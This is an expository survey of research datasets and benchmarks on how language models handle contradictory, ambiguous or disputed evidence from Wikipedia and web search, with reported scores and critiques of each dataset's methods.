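The researchers hand-graded five models' responses to 48 of the questions. When given one passage at a time, the models answered correctly 83% to 98% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct responses when the models received both passages. For the last two columns, the researchers asked the models directly whether the passages conflicted, first with the original passages and then with versions that had the contradiction removed.

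| Model | Both passages (prompt 4) | Both, told to reflect contradictions (prompt 5) | Asked whether they conflict | Asked the same after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2.1 | 20.8 | 35.4 | 66.7 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.2 | 14.6 | 4.2 | 83.3 |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.2 | 22.9 | 76.6 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.4 | 43.8 | 77.1 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4 | 6.3 | 10.4 | 89.6 | 43.8 |

The best model, Llama 3 70B, answered 10.4% of the questions correctly (5 of 48), and 43.8% when prompt 5 drew attention to contradictions. Most of the improvement came from explicit contradictions, where correct answers rose from 13.3% to 60.0%. On implicit ones they rose from 5.9% to 17.6%, a difference of about two questions. Incorrect responses were rare. The models usually gave the answer from one passage and left out the other, which earns partial credit.

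GPT-4 stands out because it could identify contradictions but rarely reported them in its answers. When Hou and colleagues asked whether the passages conflicted, it identified and explained the contradiction in 43 of 48 cases. When they asked the question itself, with the hint about contradictions, it reported both answers properly in only 5. Its low score therefore doesn't mainly reflect an inability to detect the contradiction. It typically gave the short answer that the prompt requested, such as "Paul McCole was born on 1 February 1972". Hou and colleagues think the hint helped so little because GPT-4 persistently relies on its memory. Their evidence is that GPT-4 was correct in 87.8% of cases when given only the second passage, whereas Mixtral and Llama 3 were correct in 92.7%. But these percentages fit 36 and 38 correct answers out of 41, a difference of only two questions, and Mistral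 7B did worse than GPT-4 on the same test.

The last two columns are only informative together, because a model that always reports a conflict would score 100% in one and 0% in the other. Llama 2 came fairly close to doing this, while Mixtral was just as strongly biased toward reporting no conflict. Only GPT-4 and Llama 3 average clearly above 50% across the two columns, which is what guessing would score if the graders had ignored the explanations.

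Llama 3 70B, using prompt 5, judged the responses to all 253 questions. Mistral 7B came first with 50.6% correct, ahead of Llama 3 70B with 45.8%, while GPT-4 got 15.0%. Mistral's lead is probably spurious, since this judge had accepted almost twice as many of Mistral's responses as people did. The 48 questions also may not represent the whole set well, since the same judge gave Mixtral 16.7% on those and 37.9% on all 253.

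### Newer scores

All of these models are at least two years old, and newer scores on WikiContradict are scarce. *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) uses it to test a system that checks new documents for contradictions before adding them to a collection. The system's judge is GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so even this recent score is for an old model. The judge only had to decide whether two passages conflict, which is easier than answering the question. It found 67.4% of the contradictions in the 190 instances that have two distinct passages, including 75.2% of the explicit ones and 53.6% of those that require reasoning. Every WikiContradict instance contains a contradiction, so there is no false-alarm rate, and a judge that always reported a contradiction would score 100%.

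Zahweh and colleagues ran the same system on synthetic conflicts, which allows a rare direct comparison. They used passages with the answer swapped for another name, as in the 2021 procedure, and the judge found 78.7% of these conflicts. The results differed more in the step before the judge, where the system discards pairs of passages that are not similar enough to be worth comparing. It discarded one of 211 synthetic conflicts but about 16% of the conflicts from Wikipedia. A passage with a swapped name is nearly a copy of the original, so any similarity measure will match the two, whereas two Wikipedia editors may describe the same thing with few words in common. Counting both steps, the system would catch 59.5% of the Wikipedia contradictions, considerably fewer than a developer would expect from testing it only on swapped names.

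The closest evidence for 2026 models comes from *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B write short reports from real web pages that disagree. Between 50% and 56% of the claims in the reports were supported by one page and contradicted by another. Instructions to hedge and to mention conflicts changed this by less than two percentage points, and the most detailed instructions made Qwen's result slightly worse. That looks much less encouraging than Llama 3's jump from 10.4% to 43.8%. However, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may count "page A gives X, page B gives Y" as two one-sided claims, while WikiContradict rewards exactly this kind of answer. Current frontier models could well do far better on WikiContradict than GPT-4 did, but these results can't show whether they would.

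Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) also use WikiContradict to measure what a response leaves out, in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*. The dataset is useful for this because it includes responses that reflect only one of two known passages. Their score is the share of relevant facts in the sources that the response covers. Asking a language model to list the missing facts worked surprisingly well compared with two more elaborate methods, though it was less robust.

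### Searching the whole encyclopedia

Editors can only tag the contradictions they notice, and few people have two distant articles in mind at once. Semnani and colleagues therefore start from a single fact and look for anything else in Wikipedia that contradicts it. They call a fact inconsistent if at least one such piece of evidence exists. Showing that a fact is consistent is harder than showing that it is inconsistent, because it requires checking the entire encyclopedia rather than finding one contradictory sentence.

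Their agent, CLAIRE, is a language model that can search Wikipedia repeatedly and decide after each search what to look for next. It can take up to ten steps, in which it can also request an explanation of a technical term or a note on people and things with similar names. The note helps it avoid reporting a contradiction when, for example, two different people named John Browning have different birthdays. Finally, it scores how likely the fact is to be inconsistent, from 0 to 1, and a person makes the final decision. In a small study, eight experienced Wikipedia editors found 64.7% more inconsistencies in the same time with CLAIRE than with search engines, chatbots or any other tools they chose.

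To estimate how common contradictions are, the researchers drew 700 facts at random from a copy of English Wikipedia dated November 1, 2024. CLAIRE flagged 44 of them, and people confirmed 23. The estimated share is

p = 23 / 700 = 3.3%

and the margin of error at 99% confidence is

2.576 × √(0.033 × 0.967 / 700) = 1.7 percentage points

which gives a range from 1.6% to 5.0%. Semnani and colleagues calculate that this amounts to between 37.6 million and 121.9 million facts in the whole encyclopedia.

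They describe the result as a lower bound because people checked only the 44 flagged facts, and CLAIRE must have missed some contradictions among the other 656. This reasoning is correct but incomplete, because the sample could also have contained unusually many contradictions by chance. The data therefore support only "at least 1.6%" at this level of confidence. The best estimate of what CLAIRE and a human checker would find together is 3.3%, and it is unknown how much they would miss.

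The researchers also report contradiction rates of 17.7% for history, 9.4% for technology and 5.6% for mathematics. These figures are hard to read as rates, since even the mathematics figure is well above the overall 3.3%. They may be shares of all the contradictions found, in which case they depend on how much of Wikipedia covers each subject. With 23 confirmed cases in total, any ranking of subjects is unreliable.

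### The WikiCollide dataset

At a rate of about 3%, annotators would have to check about 30 random facts to find one contradiction. So Semnani and colleagues built the dataset from facts that a model had already flagged as possibly contradicted. They took 10,000 short blocks of text from the 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors list as vital, and used GPT-4o to split these into 89,300 single facts. They then ran a simpler search with GPT-4o mini and discarded every fact for which it found no possible contradiction, which left 1,880. Annotators removed the facts that GPT-4o had extracted badly, leaving 955.

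The annotators were the authors and 17 people with graduate degrees who had passed a qualification test. For each fact, they saw the evidence CLAIRE had gathered, one argument that the fact was inconsistent and one that it was consistent. The recruited annotators took 6.5 minutes per fact on average, compared with half an hour per tag for WikiContradict. All the annotators together judged 331 of the 955 facts inconsistent, and the table shows the kinds of contradiction they involved.

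| Type | Share of the 331 |
|---|---|
| Numerical, off by one | 23.0% |
| Numerical, larger | 31.7% |
| Logical, such as a direct denial | 17.5% |
| Different definitions of a term | 10.6% |
| Dates, durations or order of events | 7.9% |
| Wrong person, place or organization | 6.0% |
| Categories | 2.1% |
| Location | 1.2% |

Numbers account for 54.7% altogether. For example, the article on the architect Oscar Niemeyer gives Lúcio Costa's age in 1936 as 29, but Costa's own article gives his date of birth as February 27, 1902, which makes him 34. Niemeyer turned 29 in 1936, so an editor probably attached his age to the wrong architect.

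Semnani and colleagues compared automatic systems by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a system scores a randomly chosen inconsistent fact higher than a randomly chosen consistent one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect ranking gives 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for flagging a fact or on the share of facts that are inconsistent, which is 28% in the validation half of WikiCollide and 41% in the test half. On the test half, CLAIRE with GPT-4o reached 75.1%. A system that searched once and then made a single judgement reached 73.0%, so the agent's repeated searching brought only a small gain. CLAIRE's accuracy was 69.3%, compared with 59.0% for answering "consistent" every time.

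The 75.1% probably underestimates performance in one way and overestimates it in another. The initial filter had removed the obviously consistent facts, leaving those most likely to look contradictory, so a random sample would be easier. On the other hand, the annotators relied on evidence that CLAIRE had found. If CLAIRE missed a contradiction, they would probably have labelled the fact consistent, and CLAIRE's low score would have counted as correct. A current model would also presumably do better than GPT-4o, which is now old.

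### What this does to the gold answer

Many question-answering datasets take their gold answers from Wikipedia and assume that it supports only one answer to each question. Semnani and colleagues applied the same method to two datasets that rely on Wikipedia. AmbigQA gives a separate answer for each reading of an ambiguous question, and 4.0% (plus or minus 1.1 points) of its examples contradict something else in Wikipedia. FEVEROUS is a collection of claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia's text and tables, and 7.3% (plus or minus 0.5 points) of the claims labelled as supported contradict something else in Wikipedia.

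One FEVEROUS claim is that François de Bourbon-Montpensier, born in 1492, became Duke of Châtellerault in 1515. Annotators found evidence for this and labelled the claim supported. But a table in another article dated the title to 1492, and an annotator who had opened that article first could have labelled the claim refuted.

For 7.3% of the labels, the answer depends on which article the annotator read, though the label isn't necessarily wrong. Here the label is right and the table is wrong, presumably because someone entered a birth year in the wrong place. A model that faithfully reported the article the annotator didn't read would lose a point. This hardly matters when comparing models that are 20 points apart, but the difference between two strong models is often smaller than 4 points.

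Contradictions within Wikipedia also matter for synthetic conflicts. AmbigQA took its questions from Natural Questions, which Longpre and colleagues also used for their swaps, so in perhaps a few percent of the swapped cases Wikipedia already contained a second answer before anyone altered the passage. If a model had memorized that second answer and gave it, the response would count as "other" and be left out of the memorization ratio, even though it came from memory.

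### What each method finds and misses

WikiContradict and WikiCollide hardly overlap in the contradictions they can contain. Most of the contradictions in WikiContradict lie within a single article, including those about the *Lusitania* and the monks. CLAIRE is instructed to look for contradictions only in articles other than the one a fact comes from, so it would have missed both unless another article repeated one of the numbers. The 3.3% therefore excludes contradictions within an article, which is another reason to think the true rate is higher.

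Tags are also extremely rare. Even the low estimate of 37.6 million inconsistent facts is about 31,000 for every tagged article in 2024. Tagged cases are those that someone noticed but nobody fixed, so they probably over-represent neglected articles and questions that are hard to settle. CLAIRE depends on its search results instead, so it should do best when two articles describe the same thing in similar words. It also wrongly flagged differences that a better-informed reader would accept. One editor in the user study complained that it treated Palladian and Georgian architecture as mutually exclusive.

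Edit histories are a third, much larger source. *MOLDCAST* (2026) describes a benchmark of about 21,000 sentence pairs from real Wikipedia revisions. Each pair consists of a sentence before and after an edit, where one version supports a claim and the other refutes it. However, the two versions never appeared in Wikipedia at the same time, and an edit may only record that a number has gone up. The pairs are therefore good for testing whether a system can recognize opposing statements, but not for finding out what Wikipedia's editors disagree about.

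Semnani and colleagues report that Wikipedia editors have since resolved many of the contradictions behind WikiContradict, which in their view makes its labels less accurate. The dataset is still a fair test of whether a model detects contradictions, because the stored passages still contradict each other. But a model with newer training data or live access to Wikipedia may have access to the editors' resolution, and it gets only partial credit for favoring that answer, as can now happen with the Chartreuse question.

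Some of these contradictions also probably aren't disagreements, because nobody is defending either answer. Hou and colleagues include a question about when Marina Baker was born, with the answers 8 December 1967 and 12 August 1967. Both are readings of 8/12/1967, so one editor probably put the day first and another the month. Another question is about when shipbuilders laid down HMS *Royal George*, with the answers 1746 and 8 January 1747. The English year began on March 25 until 1752, so these may well be the same date. Hou and colleagues' article contains a slip of this kind, giving the share of questions that don't take a yes or no as 61% in the text and 47% in a table.

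Other questions in the same dataset reflect real differences of opinion or definition. For example, whether the Baltic is a mediterranean sea (in oceanography, one that exchanges little water with the ocean) depends on whose definition is used, and the best response presents both sides evenly. For Marina Baker's birthday, though, a more useful response would point out that someone probably switched the day and the month. If it also said which date is more likely, it would no longer be correct under the rule.

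A few gold answers are doubtful. One question is when Paul Fraisse became director of an institute at the University of Paris. All five models' responses included 1961, several with the explanation that he became sole director that year after a colleague stepped down. The accepted answers are 1952 and 1965, so a response of "1961" counts as incorrect.

Datasets also differ in what they count as a contradiction. WikiContradict counts an estate described as both 20 acres and 20.5 acres. WikiCollide's annotators did not count two articles that valued a 1904 subway fare of 5 cents at $2 and $1.70 in today's money, because the $2 figure might be rounded. The same model could therefore appear to flag too many contradictions on one dataset and too few on the other.

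Marking slips separately would help, but WikiCollide's "off by one" category doesn't quite do this. One of its examples is the date of the oldest known sentence in Egyptian, which one article gives as the 28th century BC and another as about 2690 BC, in the 27th. A third article gives "28th or 27th century BC", which suggests that the editors were copying from scholars who don't know which century is right.

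## Collecting conflicts from ambiguous questions and search results

Two pages can answer a question differently without contradicting each other when the question is ambiguous. Asked "What is the capital of Georgia?", one page may give Tbilisi and another Atlanta, and both are right because one is about the country and the other about the US state. Datasets built from ambiguous questions or search results contain many such cases, and a response that treats them as contradictions misleads the person who asked.

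Making a question more precise can show whether its answers really conflict or the question was just ambiguous. "What is the capital of Georgia?" has only one answer once the question specifies the US state, but "How many monks know the whole Chartreuse recipe?" still has two conflicting answers, "two" and "none". The added detail must be about the world, such as a person, place, date or definition, because adding "according to the first page" would remove any contradiction.

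By this test, some of the contradictions in WikiContradict are ambiguities. For example, the two dates for HMS *Royal George* probably differ only because of different conventions for when the year begins.

Answers can also vary when the question has only one reading. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, give the example "Where is the Colosseum?", which can be correctly answered with Rome, Italy or Europe. They call a question ambiguous only if two of its valid answers can't both be true under one interpretation. Their detector has a language model propose answers and checks each pair for contradiction. A made-up answer tends to contradict all the others, while real ambiguity produces contradictions throughout the set. On factual questions, the detector reached an F1 of 61.3 for ambiguous questions and 85.7 for unambiguous ones, compared with 50.9 and 72.4 for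 the best earlier methods. It presumably has most trouble with readings that the language model seldom proposes, since these would look much like errors.

### Finding every reading

*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020), the main source of ambiguous questions, took 14,042 search queries from Natural Questions. Annotators looked for every plausible answer to each one, using a search box restricted to English Wikipedia. If they found more than one, they rewrote the question for each answer, changing as little as possible, so that only that answer fitted. For example, the first Harry Potter film came out on 4 November 2001 if the question is about the premiere at the Odeon Leicester Square, and on 16 November if it is about cinemas generally.

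Many of these ambiguities are hard to see without looking up the answer. In a sample of 100 questions, 39% could refer to more than one event, such as the informal and legal weddings of two characters in *Grey's Anatomy*. In 27%, a property was unclear, such as whether an episode count includes a special, and 23% contained a name or description that fits more than one thing. Time caused ambiguity in 13%. Some questions had more than one of these problems.

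Two annotators answered each development and test question separately, and a third person checked and combined their answers. More than half of these questions have several answers, compared with 47% of the training questions, which had one annotator each and no check. The training figure is probably lower because a single annotator overlooks some readings. "Unambiguous" in this dataset therefore means that nobody found a second reading.

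A model's response is a set of answers, which Min and colleagues score with F1. If the model gives m answers, the reference has n, and c of the model's answers are correct, then

precision P = c / m, recall R = c / n, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

One question is where *Snow White and the Huntsman* was filmed, and the reference answers are the United Kingdom, Marloes Sands Beach and Gateholm island. A model that gave the first two had a precision of 1, a recall of 2/3 and an F1 of 0.8. If it had given only one of them, its F1 would have been 0.5. A stricter version of the score also compares the model's rewritten questions with the annotators' and reduces the credit for a correct answer if the rewrite changes the wrong words. The response with two answers scored 0.69 on this version.

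The best model in 2020 had a precision of 49.6% and a recall of 25.3% on questions with several answers. Min and colleagues examined 20 partly correct responses, and in 15 of them the model had given only one answer. Similarly, models later tested on WikiContradict usually reported only one side of a contradiction.

A list of answers doesn't show why they differ, so for *ASQA*, Stelmakh, Luan and colleagues (2022) had annotators write a paragraph for each of 6,316 ambiguous AmbigQA questions, covering all the short answers and how they relate. For the question of who ruled France in 1830, a good response names both rulers and mentions the revolution that replaced one with the other. Stelmakh and colleagues left out another 474 questions, 7% of those they started with, because the annotators had doubts about the proposed readings.

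Lee and colleagues also reclassified 206 AmbigQA questions as unambiguous. One asks where the oldest bristlecone pine is, and its answers name the peak, the state and the country. AmbigQA therefore treats some ambiguous questions as unambiguous and some unambiguous ones as ambiguous. Semnani and colleagues found that 4.0% of its examples contradict something else in Wikipedia.

Second readings can distort the memorization ratio in the same way as contradictions in Wikipedia. They could do so much more often, because about half of these questions have one. If researchers replaced 16 November in a passage about the Harry Potter film, a model's memorized answer of "4 November", the date of the premiere, would count as "other".

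### Answers that depend on time or place

People often don't notice that a question depends on when or where someone asks it, because they assume the answer should apply here and now. Zhang and Choi (2021), in *SituatedQA*, estimate that about 16.5% of the questions in the open version of Natural Questions depend on time or place. They also think AmbigQA's figure of 13% for time dependence is too low, partly because annotators may not regard a question as ambiguous if it has only one answer today.

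For questions that depend on time, Zhang and Choi's annotators wrote a short timeline with the current answer, the previous one and the dates of each. Questions that depend on place were scarce, since annotators of earlier datasets had often rejected them as unclear, so Zhang and Choi used a program to delete place names from existing questions. For example, the answer to "When was the last time states were created?" is 1959 for the United States and 1 October 1996 for Nigeria. The facts are real, but the ambiguity about place is mostly synthetic, and many of these questions are ones nobody would have asked in that form.

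The dates can be used to test whether newer documents correct an outdated system. Zhang and Choi took a retrieval system trained on questions collected around 2018 and replaced its 2018 copy of Wikipedia with one from February 2021. On questions whose answers had changed, accuracy rose from 7.2% to 11.5%, still far below the 26.6% on questions whose answers had stayed the same. Training on newer answers raised accuracy on the changed questions to 17.2%. Newer text was evidently not enough to correct the system, but it's unclear whether the system failed to find the right passage or found it and still gave an old answer.

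When a question didn't state a place, the system tended to answer as if an American had asked. It was right in 23.8% of the cases about the United States, of which there were only 42, and in 2.9% of those about rarely mentioned places. These low scores are partly due to the scoring method. Zhang and Choi answered a sample of the questions themselves and matched the reference in 57% of cases for time and 34% for place. Their answers often failed to match because they had written a date differently or understood the question another way.

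### Several people with one name

In AmbigQA, a model has to find the documents as well as read them. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) supplies the documents, so any failure must come from how the model uses them. It draws on Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the people, places and things that share a name.

For each name, a program looks for two passages about different entities with that name that share a phrase of four to nine words, which suggests that they cover a similar topic. A language model then writes a question that the two passages answer differently. GPT-4 wrote the first questions, and a smaller model trained on its output wrote the rest. Another model looks for further answers in passages about other entities with the same name, and a natural language inference classifier checks that the passages support the answers. The dataset has 36,098 questions, with an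 average of 2.92 answers each. The researchers checked 100 by hand and found a wrong answer in 4% and a passage that mixed up two entities with the same name in 2%.

One question asks which state Judge Day was born in. The passages describe three judges of that name: Charles Bernard Day from Alabama, Edward William Day from Rhode Island and William Louis Day from Ohio. The researchers sort responses into five kinds. The table illustrates each kind with this question and gives its share of responses when the models received only the relevant passages and no examples of good responses.

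| Kind | Response about Judge Day | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Gives all three full names, each with the right state | 38.9% | 32.8% | 7.0% |
| Partial | Gives one or two full names, each with the right state | 25.0% | 41.9% | 47.4% |
| Ambiguous | "Judge Day was born in Ohio." | 12.0% | 4.4% | 18.9% |
| Merged | "Judge Day was born in Alabama, Rhode Island, and Ohio." | 21.0% | 18.9% | 20.2% |
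| None | Gives no answer | 3.1% | 2.0% | 6.5% |

A program assigns these labels by looking for words from each answer and each full name, and its labels agreed well with a person's (kappa 0.83). The researchers consider merged responses the most harmful. In one, Llama 2 7B combined two senators named Grundy into one man who served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838.

Reading the passages was not the main difficulty, since the models gave about 77% to 86% of the words in the correct answer when they received one passage at a time. The problem may have been the prompt, which only told them to answer from the passages and didn't ask for a complete list. With two examples of complete responses in the prompt, GPT-4's share of complete responses rose from 38.9% to 58.6%, and its share of merged ones fell from 21.0% to 12.8%. All of these models are now old, and newer ones would presumably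 do better.

AmbigDocs and WikiContradict reward nearly opposite behaviour when, for example, two passages give different birthplaces. In AmbigDocs the passages describe different people, so a model can treat both birthplaces as true if it makes clear that they belong to different people. Doing so is wrong in WikiContradict, where both passages describe the same person. Comparing the answers isn't enough to do well on both datasets, because the model also has to work out whether the passages describe the same person.

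### Search results for questions labelled unambiguous

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) tried to remove ambiguity and see how much conflict was left. Their dataset, QACC, has 1,510 questions that AmbigQA labels unambiguous. They searched Google for each question and showed an annotator the website name and snippet (the short extract Google displays) for up to ten results. About 25% of the questions had conflicting results, and 10% had at least three different answers.

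Liu and colleagues define a conflict by imagining someone who answers the question several times, using a different search result each time. If any two of the answers differ, the results conflict. They chose this definition, which is looser than contradiction in natural language inference, because a different answer can mislead a model even if the text containing it is true.

The annotators had passed a qualification test that 29 of 41 candidates failed, but each question had only one annotator. One of the researchers checked 50 questions and chose the same correct answer as the original annotators 88% of the time. Their agreement on whether there was a conflict had a kappa of 0.615. If both saw conflicts in about a quarter of the questions, this kappa means they agreed on about 43 of the 50. Seven disagreements would be a lot when only 12 or 13 questions contain a conflict.

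When there was a conflict, the annotators chose the answer they thought correct and gave their reasons, sometimes more than one. The most common reason was that most of the results supported the answer. "Most" is loose here, since at least half the results supported a single answer in only 29% of the conflicts. Annotators also cited trustworthy sources and their own knowledge or common sense, and less often how recent a result was. Their choices became the gold answers. GPT-4o mini matched the gold answer exactly on 42.5% of the questions with conflicts and 54.1% of the others. Some of that gap may come from wrong gold answers, which are more likely where the results disagree.

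### What the 25% measures

The examples that Liu and colleagues provide suggest that the 25% includes clear questions whose search results give different answers without contradicting each other. One asks when Croatia finished third in the football World Cup. A result from July 2018 mentions 1998, results from December 2022 mention 2022, and Wikipedia gives both. All are correct, because Croatia finished third in both years. AmbigQA's annotators worked in early 2020, when 1998 was the only answer.

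Another example question is who played Spock's father in *Star Trek*. Mark Lenard played him in the original series and Ben Cross in the 2009 film. A third is how many Earth years Venus takes to orbit the Sun. The results give 0.615 years, 224.7 days and 243 days. The first two are equal, and the third is how long Venus takes to turn on its axis. A more precise question or a closer reading would resolve each of these disagreements. Liu and colleagues chose the examples to explain the task, so they don't show how common such cases are, but they do show that annotators were taught to count them as conflicts. Annotators were also encouraged to accept anything relevant to the question as a possible answer.

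Short snippets also cause some of the apparent conflict. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) reused questions from QACC and SituatedQA for their dataset, CONFLICTS, and found that snippets often lack the context needed to resolve a disagreement. For "When did Toyota first come?", the snippets gave 1933, 1937 and 1955. The full articles showed that these dates were for different events, such as the creation of company divisions and the release of early cars. This is partly a retrieval problem, because the search engine found suitable pages but displayed too little of them.

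The 25% is therefore best understood as the share of these questions for which ten Google snippets contain more than one candidate answer. It includes real contradictions, but also ambiguity that AmbigQA's annotators missed, answers that have since changed, and snippets about something slightly different. The share with real contradictions is probably much lower, but nobody can calculate it from the published labels, which don't distinguish these causes. The 25% is still informative for a developer whose system reads only snippets, because the system has to handle all of these cases.

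When Liu and colleagues kept only results from trusted sources (Wikipedia, government sites and universities) wherever there were any, GPT-4o mini's F1 fell from 67.3 to 62.0 overall and from 59.3 to 57.5 on questions with conflicts. The trusted pages may have lacked the answer more often.

### Real ambiguity with invented errors

A search system may return pages about different people with the same name along with pages that are wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAMDocs, which covers both problems by adding synthetic errors to natural ambiguity. It takes 500 questions from AmbigDocs and keeps one to three correct answers for each. One to three real web passages support each answer, so some answers have more support than others. The researchers then add up to two passages with the correct answer replaced by a false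 one, as in the 2021 procedure, and up to two irrelevant or poor-quality ones.

In one example, the question is when Michael Jordan was born. The basketball player was born in 1963 and the professor Michael I. Jordan in 1956, while an altered passage gives 1998. A response is correct only if it includes both 1963 and 1956 and leaves out 1998.

| Model | No passages | All passages in one prompt | Debate |
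|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

In the debate method, separate copies of the model each read one passage and defend its answer over up to three rounds, and another copy combines the results. The scores are low partly because a question counts as right only if the model handles every answer correctly. A model that handled each of two true answers and one false answer correctly 70% of the time, independently, would get the whole question right 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). With the debate method, about 69% of the answers Llama 3.3 gave were correct.

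The passages also help more with one part of the task than the other. The real passages usually contain details that distinguish a basketball player from a professor. Nothing in the altered passage shows that it is false, except any awkward wording left by the swap. If the altered passage clearly describes the basketball player, the model has two birth dates for one man and must choose between them from memory or by counting passages. If it doesn't, the model could reasonably conclude that it describes a third Michael Jordan.

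Choosing the answer with the most supporting passages works only while the true passages outnumber the false ones. In a further test, Wang and colleagues gave each of two correct answers one supporting passage and added up to three passages with the same false answer. Llama 3.3's score with all the passages in one prompt fell by 46%. By then the false answer had the most support, so the reason QACC's annotators gave most often for their choices would have led to the wrong answer.

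## Collecting disputed claims from the web and from fact-checking

People can disagree about a question even when they agree on what it means, because the evidence is mixed or because they weigh it differently. To collect such disputes, some researchers search the web for pages on both sides of a controversial question. Others reuse fact-checking datasets, in which annotators have already marked pieces of evidence as supporting or refuting a claim.

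### Machine-written questions and real web pages

For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built the ConflictingQA dataset from web search results. They had GPT-4 write yes/no questions with disputed answers in 191 categories, from volcanology to etiquette. GPT-3.5 Turbo turned each question into a positive and a negative statement, such as "Aspartame is safe" and "Aspartame is harmful", and the researchers took the top 20 Google results for each statement. They kept the passage from each page that best matched the question, usually a few hundred words long. Two language models then judged whether the passage answered yes or no, and the researchers dropped it if the two disagreed or found it irrelevant.

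In the last filter, the model under test reads each passage next to an empty one, and the passage stays in the dataset only if the model gives the labelled answer. ConflictingQA therefore differs slightly from model to model. The version for Llama 2 has 238 questions and 2,208 passages.

The passages are natural, since people published all of them, but the questions are artificial and some are odd. For example, "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?" has no yes-or-no answer. The balance between the sides is also partly artificial. Someone wondering about aspartame normally types one query, whereas Wan and colleagues sent two, each worded to find one side. They noticed that the two searches returned many of the same pages, so this may not matter much. They also removed web addresses, dates and page headings, which a person would use to judge a page.

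Their main example is the question "is aspartame linked to cancer?" The passage for "yes" comes from *Medical News Today* and describes a large study that found a 13% higher risk of cancer among heavy users of artificial sweeteners. The passage for "no" is a Reuters report that the World Health Organization's cancer agency was about to list aspartame as possibly carcinogenic, and much of it quotes industry groups who object. It also mentions a French study, apparently the same one, and notes that it could not prove aspartame caused the cancers. The articles differ on whether "linked" means that two things occur together or that one causes the other, but they hardly disagree about the evidence.

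### What sways a model

Wan and colleagues measure how convincing a passage is by its win rate. They pair the passage with those on the opposite side, tell the model to answer using only the two texts, and count how often it sides with the passage:

win rate = comparisons in which the model gives the passage's answer / all comparisons

Each pair appears in both orders, so a model that always followed the first text would give every passage a win rate of 50%.

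The researchers first looked for features related to a high win rate. Readability and vocabulary variety made no difference. Similarity between the passage and the question was strongly related to win rate for every model except GPT-4, for which the analysis had only 38 passages, compared with at least 242 for each other model.

The researchers then used Claude Instant for most of their edits to the passages that answered yes, and compared each edit with a control that only added "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Adding scientific references, a neutral tone or technical language had little effect on the win rate or lowered it. Edits that made the passage more relevant to the question raised it substantially, even when they only added an opening line stating which question the text was about. The researchers conclude that models rely too much on relevance and largely ignore features people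 use to judge credibility.

The opening line is the best evidence for this because it adds no argument, whereas some of the other relevance edits also make the passage's answer clearer. One adds a sentence that makes the answer obvious, and another tells Claude to emphasize the sentences that answer the question. The style edits have side effects too. For the edit that adds information, Claude had to write six sentences unrelated to the question, so it is not surprising that they didn't help. In the published example of a more neutral tone, the claim that landline phones are secure was weakened to say that they "may offer more secure communication". The comparison with people relies on earlier studies, since nobody asked people to judge these passages.

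*MillStone* (2025), which measures how open-minded models are, raises another objection, that the prompts in ConflictingQA may strongly bias the response. For example, "Are electric cars really green?" invites doubt before the model has read anything. Such bias matters more when measuring which side a model leans towards than when comparing two versions of a passage, because the comparison keeps the question the same.

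Who wrote a text can affect which claims models favor. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) named the sources and put the conflicting information in tables to limit the influence of writing style. Models then clearly preferred the sources presumed to be more credible. This is compatible with the result from Wan and colleagues, who had removed most of the clues about who wrote each text, although the 2026 result comes from synthetic conflicts.

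### Several documents on each side

A search usually returns more than one page for each side of a dispute. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) therefore introduces GroupQA, a larger dataset of the same kind, with 15,058 web documents and 1,635 questions written by GPT-4o. Two language models labelled each document's position and rated the document's strength based on whether it cited sources or experts. They rated 75% of the documents weak.

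In one experiment, Naphade gave each model a set of documents that all opposed its initial answer. Some sets contained different documents, and others contained paraphrases of a single document. The paraphrases changed 70% to 77% of the answers, depending on the model, while the different documents changed 63% to 68%. Naphade concludes that repeating an argument can persuade a model more than independent support does.

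When an answer did change, though, it took fewer different documents (1.3 to 1.5 on average) than paraphrases (1.7 to 2.2). The average question has fewer than five documents on each side, so the different documents may have run out before the paraphrases did.

According to the review of earlier work in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026), Schuster and colleagues found that repetition can reverse the preference for credible sources in 13 open models. The review also mentions that duplicates and paraphrases hardly improve accuracy, while varied documents improve it a lot. If both findings hold, repetition can change a model's answer without making it much more likely to be right.

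Naphade also reports that documents sway larger models less, but one of the figures behind this is doubtful. The paper gives the average shift in Llama 3.1 70B's probability of answering "yes", regardless of direction, as 0.7 percentage points, yet documents changed 12.1% of the model's answers. The 0.7 is almost exactly the difference between the model's average probabilities before and after reading, in which shifts towards "yes" and "no" cancel out.

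### From fact-checks to pairs of answers

*Consensus or Conflict?*, by Nachshoni, Cattan and colleagues (2025), starts from claims that have already been through fact-checking, as does DRUID, another dataset of real evidence. Their dataset, NatConfQA, draws on CLIMATE-FEVER, which has climate claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and HealthVer, which has health claims with evidence from scientific abstracts about COVID-19. They built it as follows:

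1. The researchers grouped the evidence by claim and kept 188 claims with both supporting and refuting evidence. HealthVer has many near-duplicates, so they took only one claim for each of its 55 topics.
2. They replaced each evidence sentence with the paragraph or abstract it came from, since a search system would return longer texts.
3. An annotator checked whether the evidence really conflicted.
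4. The annotator wrote an open question, such as one beginning with "what" or "how", and listed the answers that the evidence gave.
5. The annotator labelled every pair of answers as conflicting or not.
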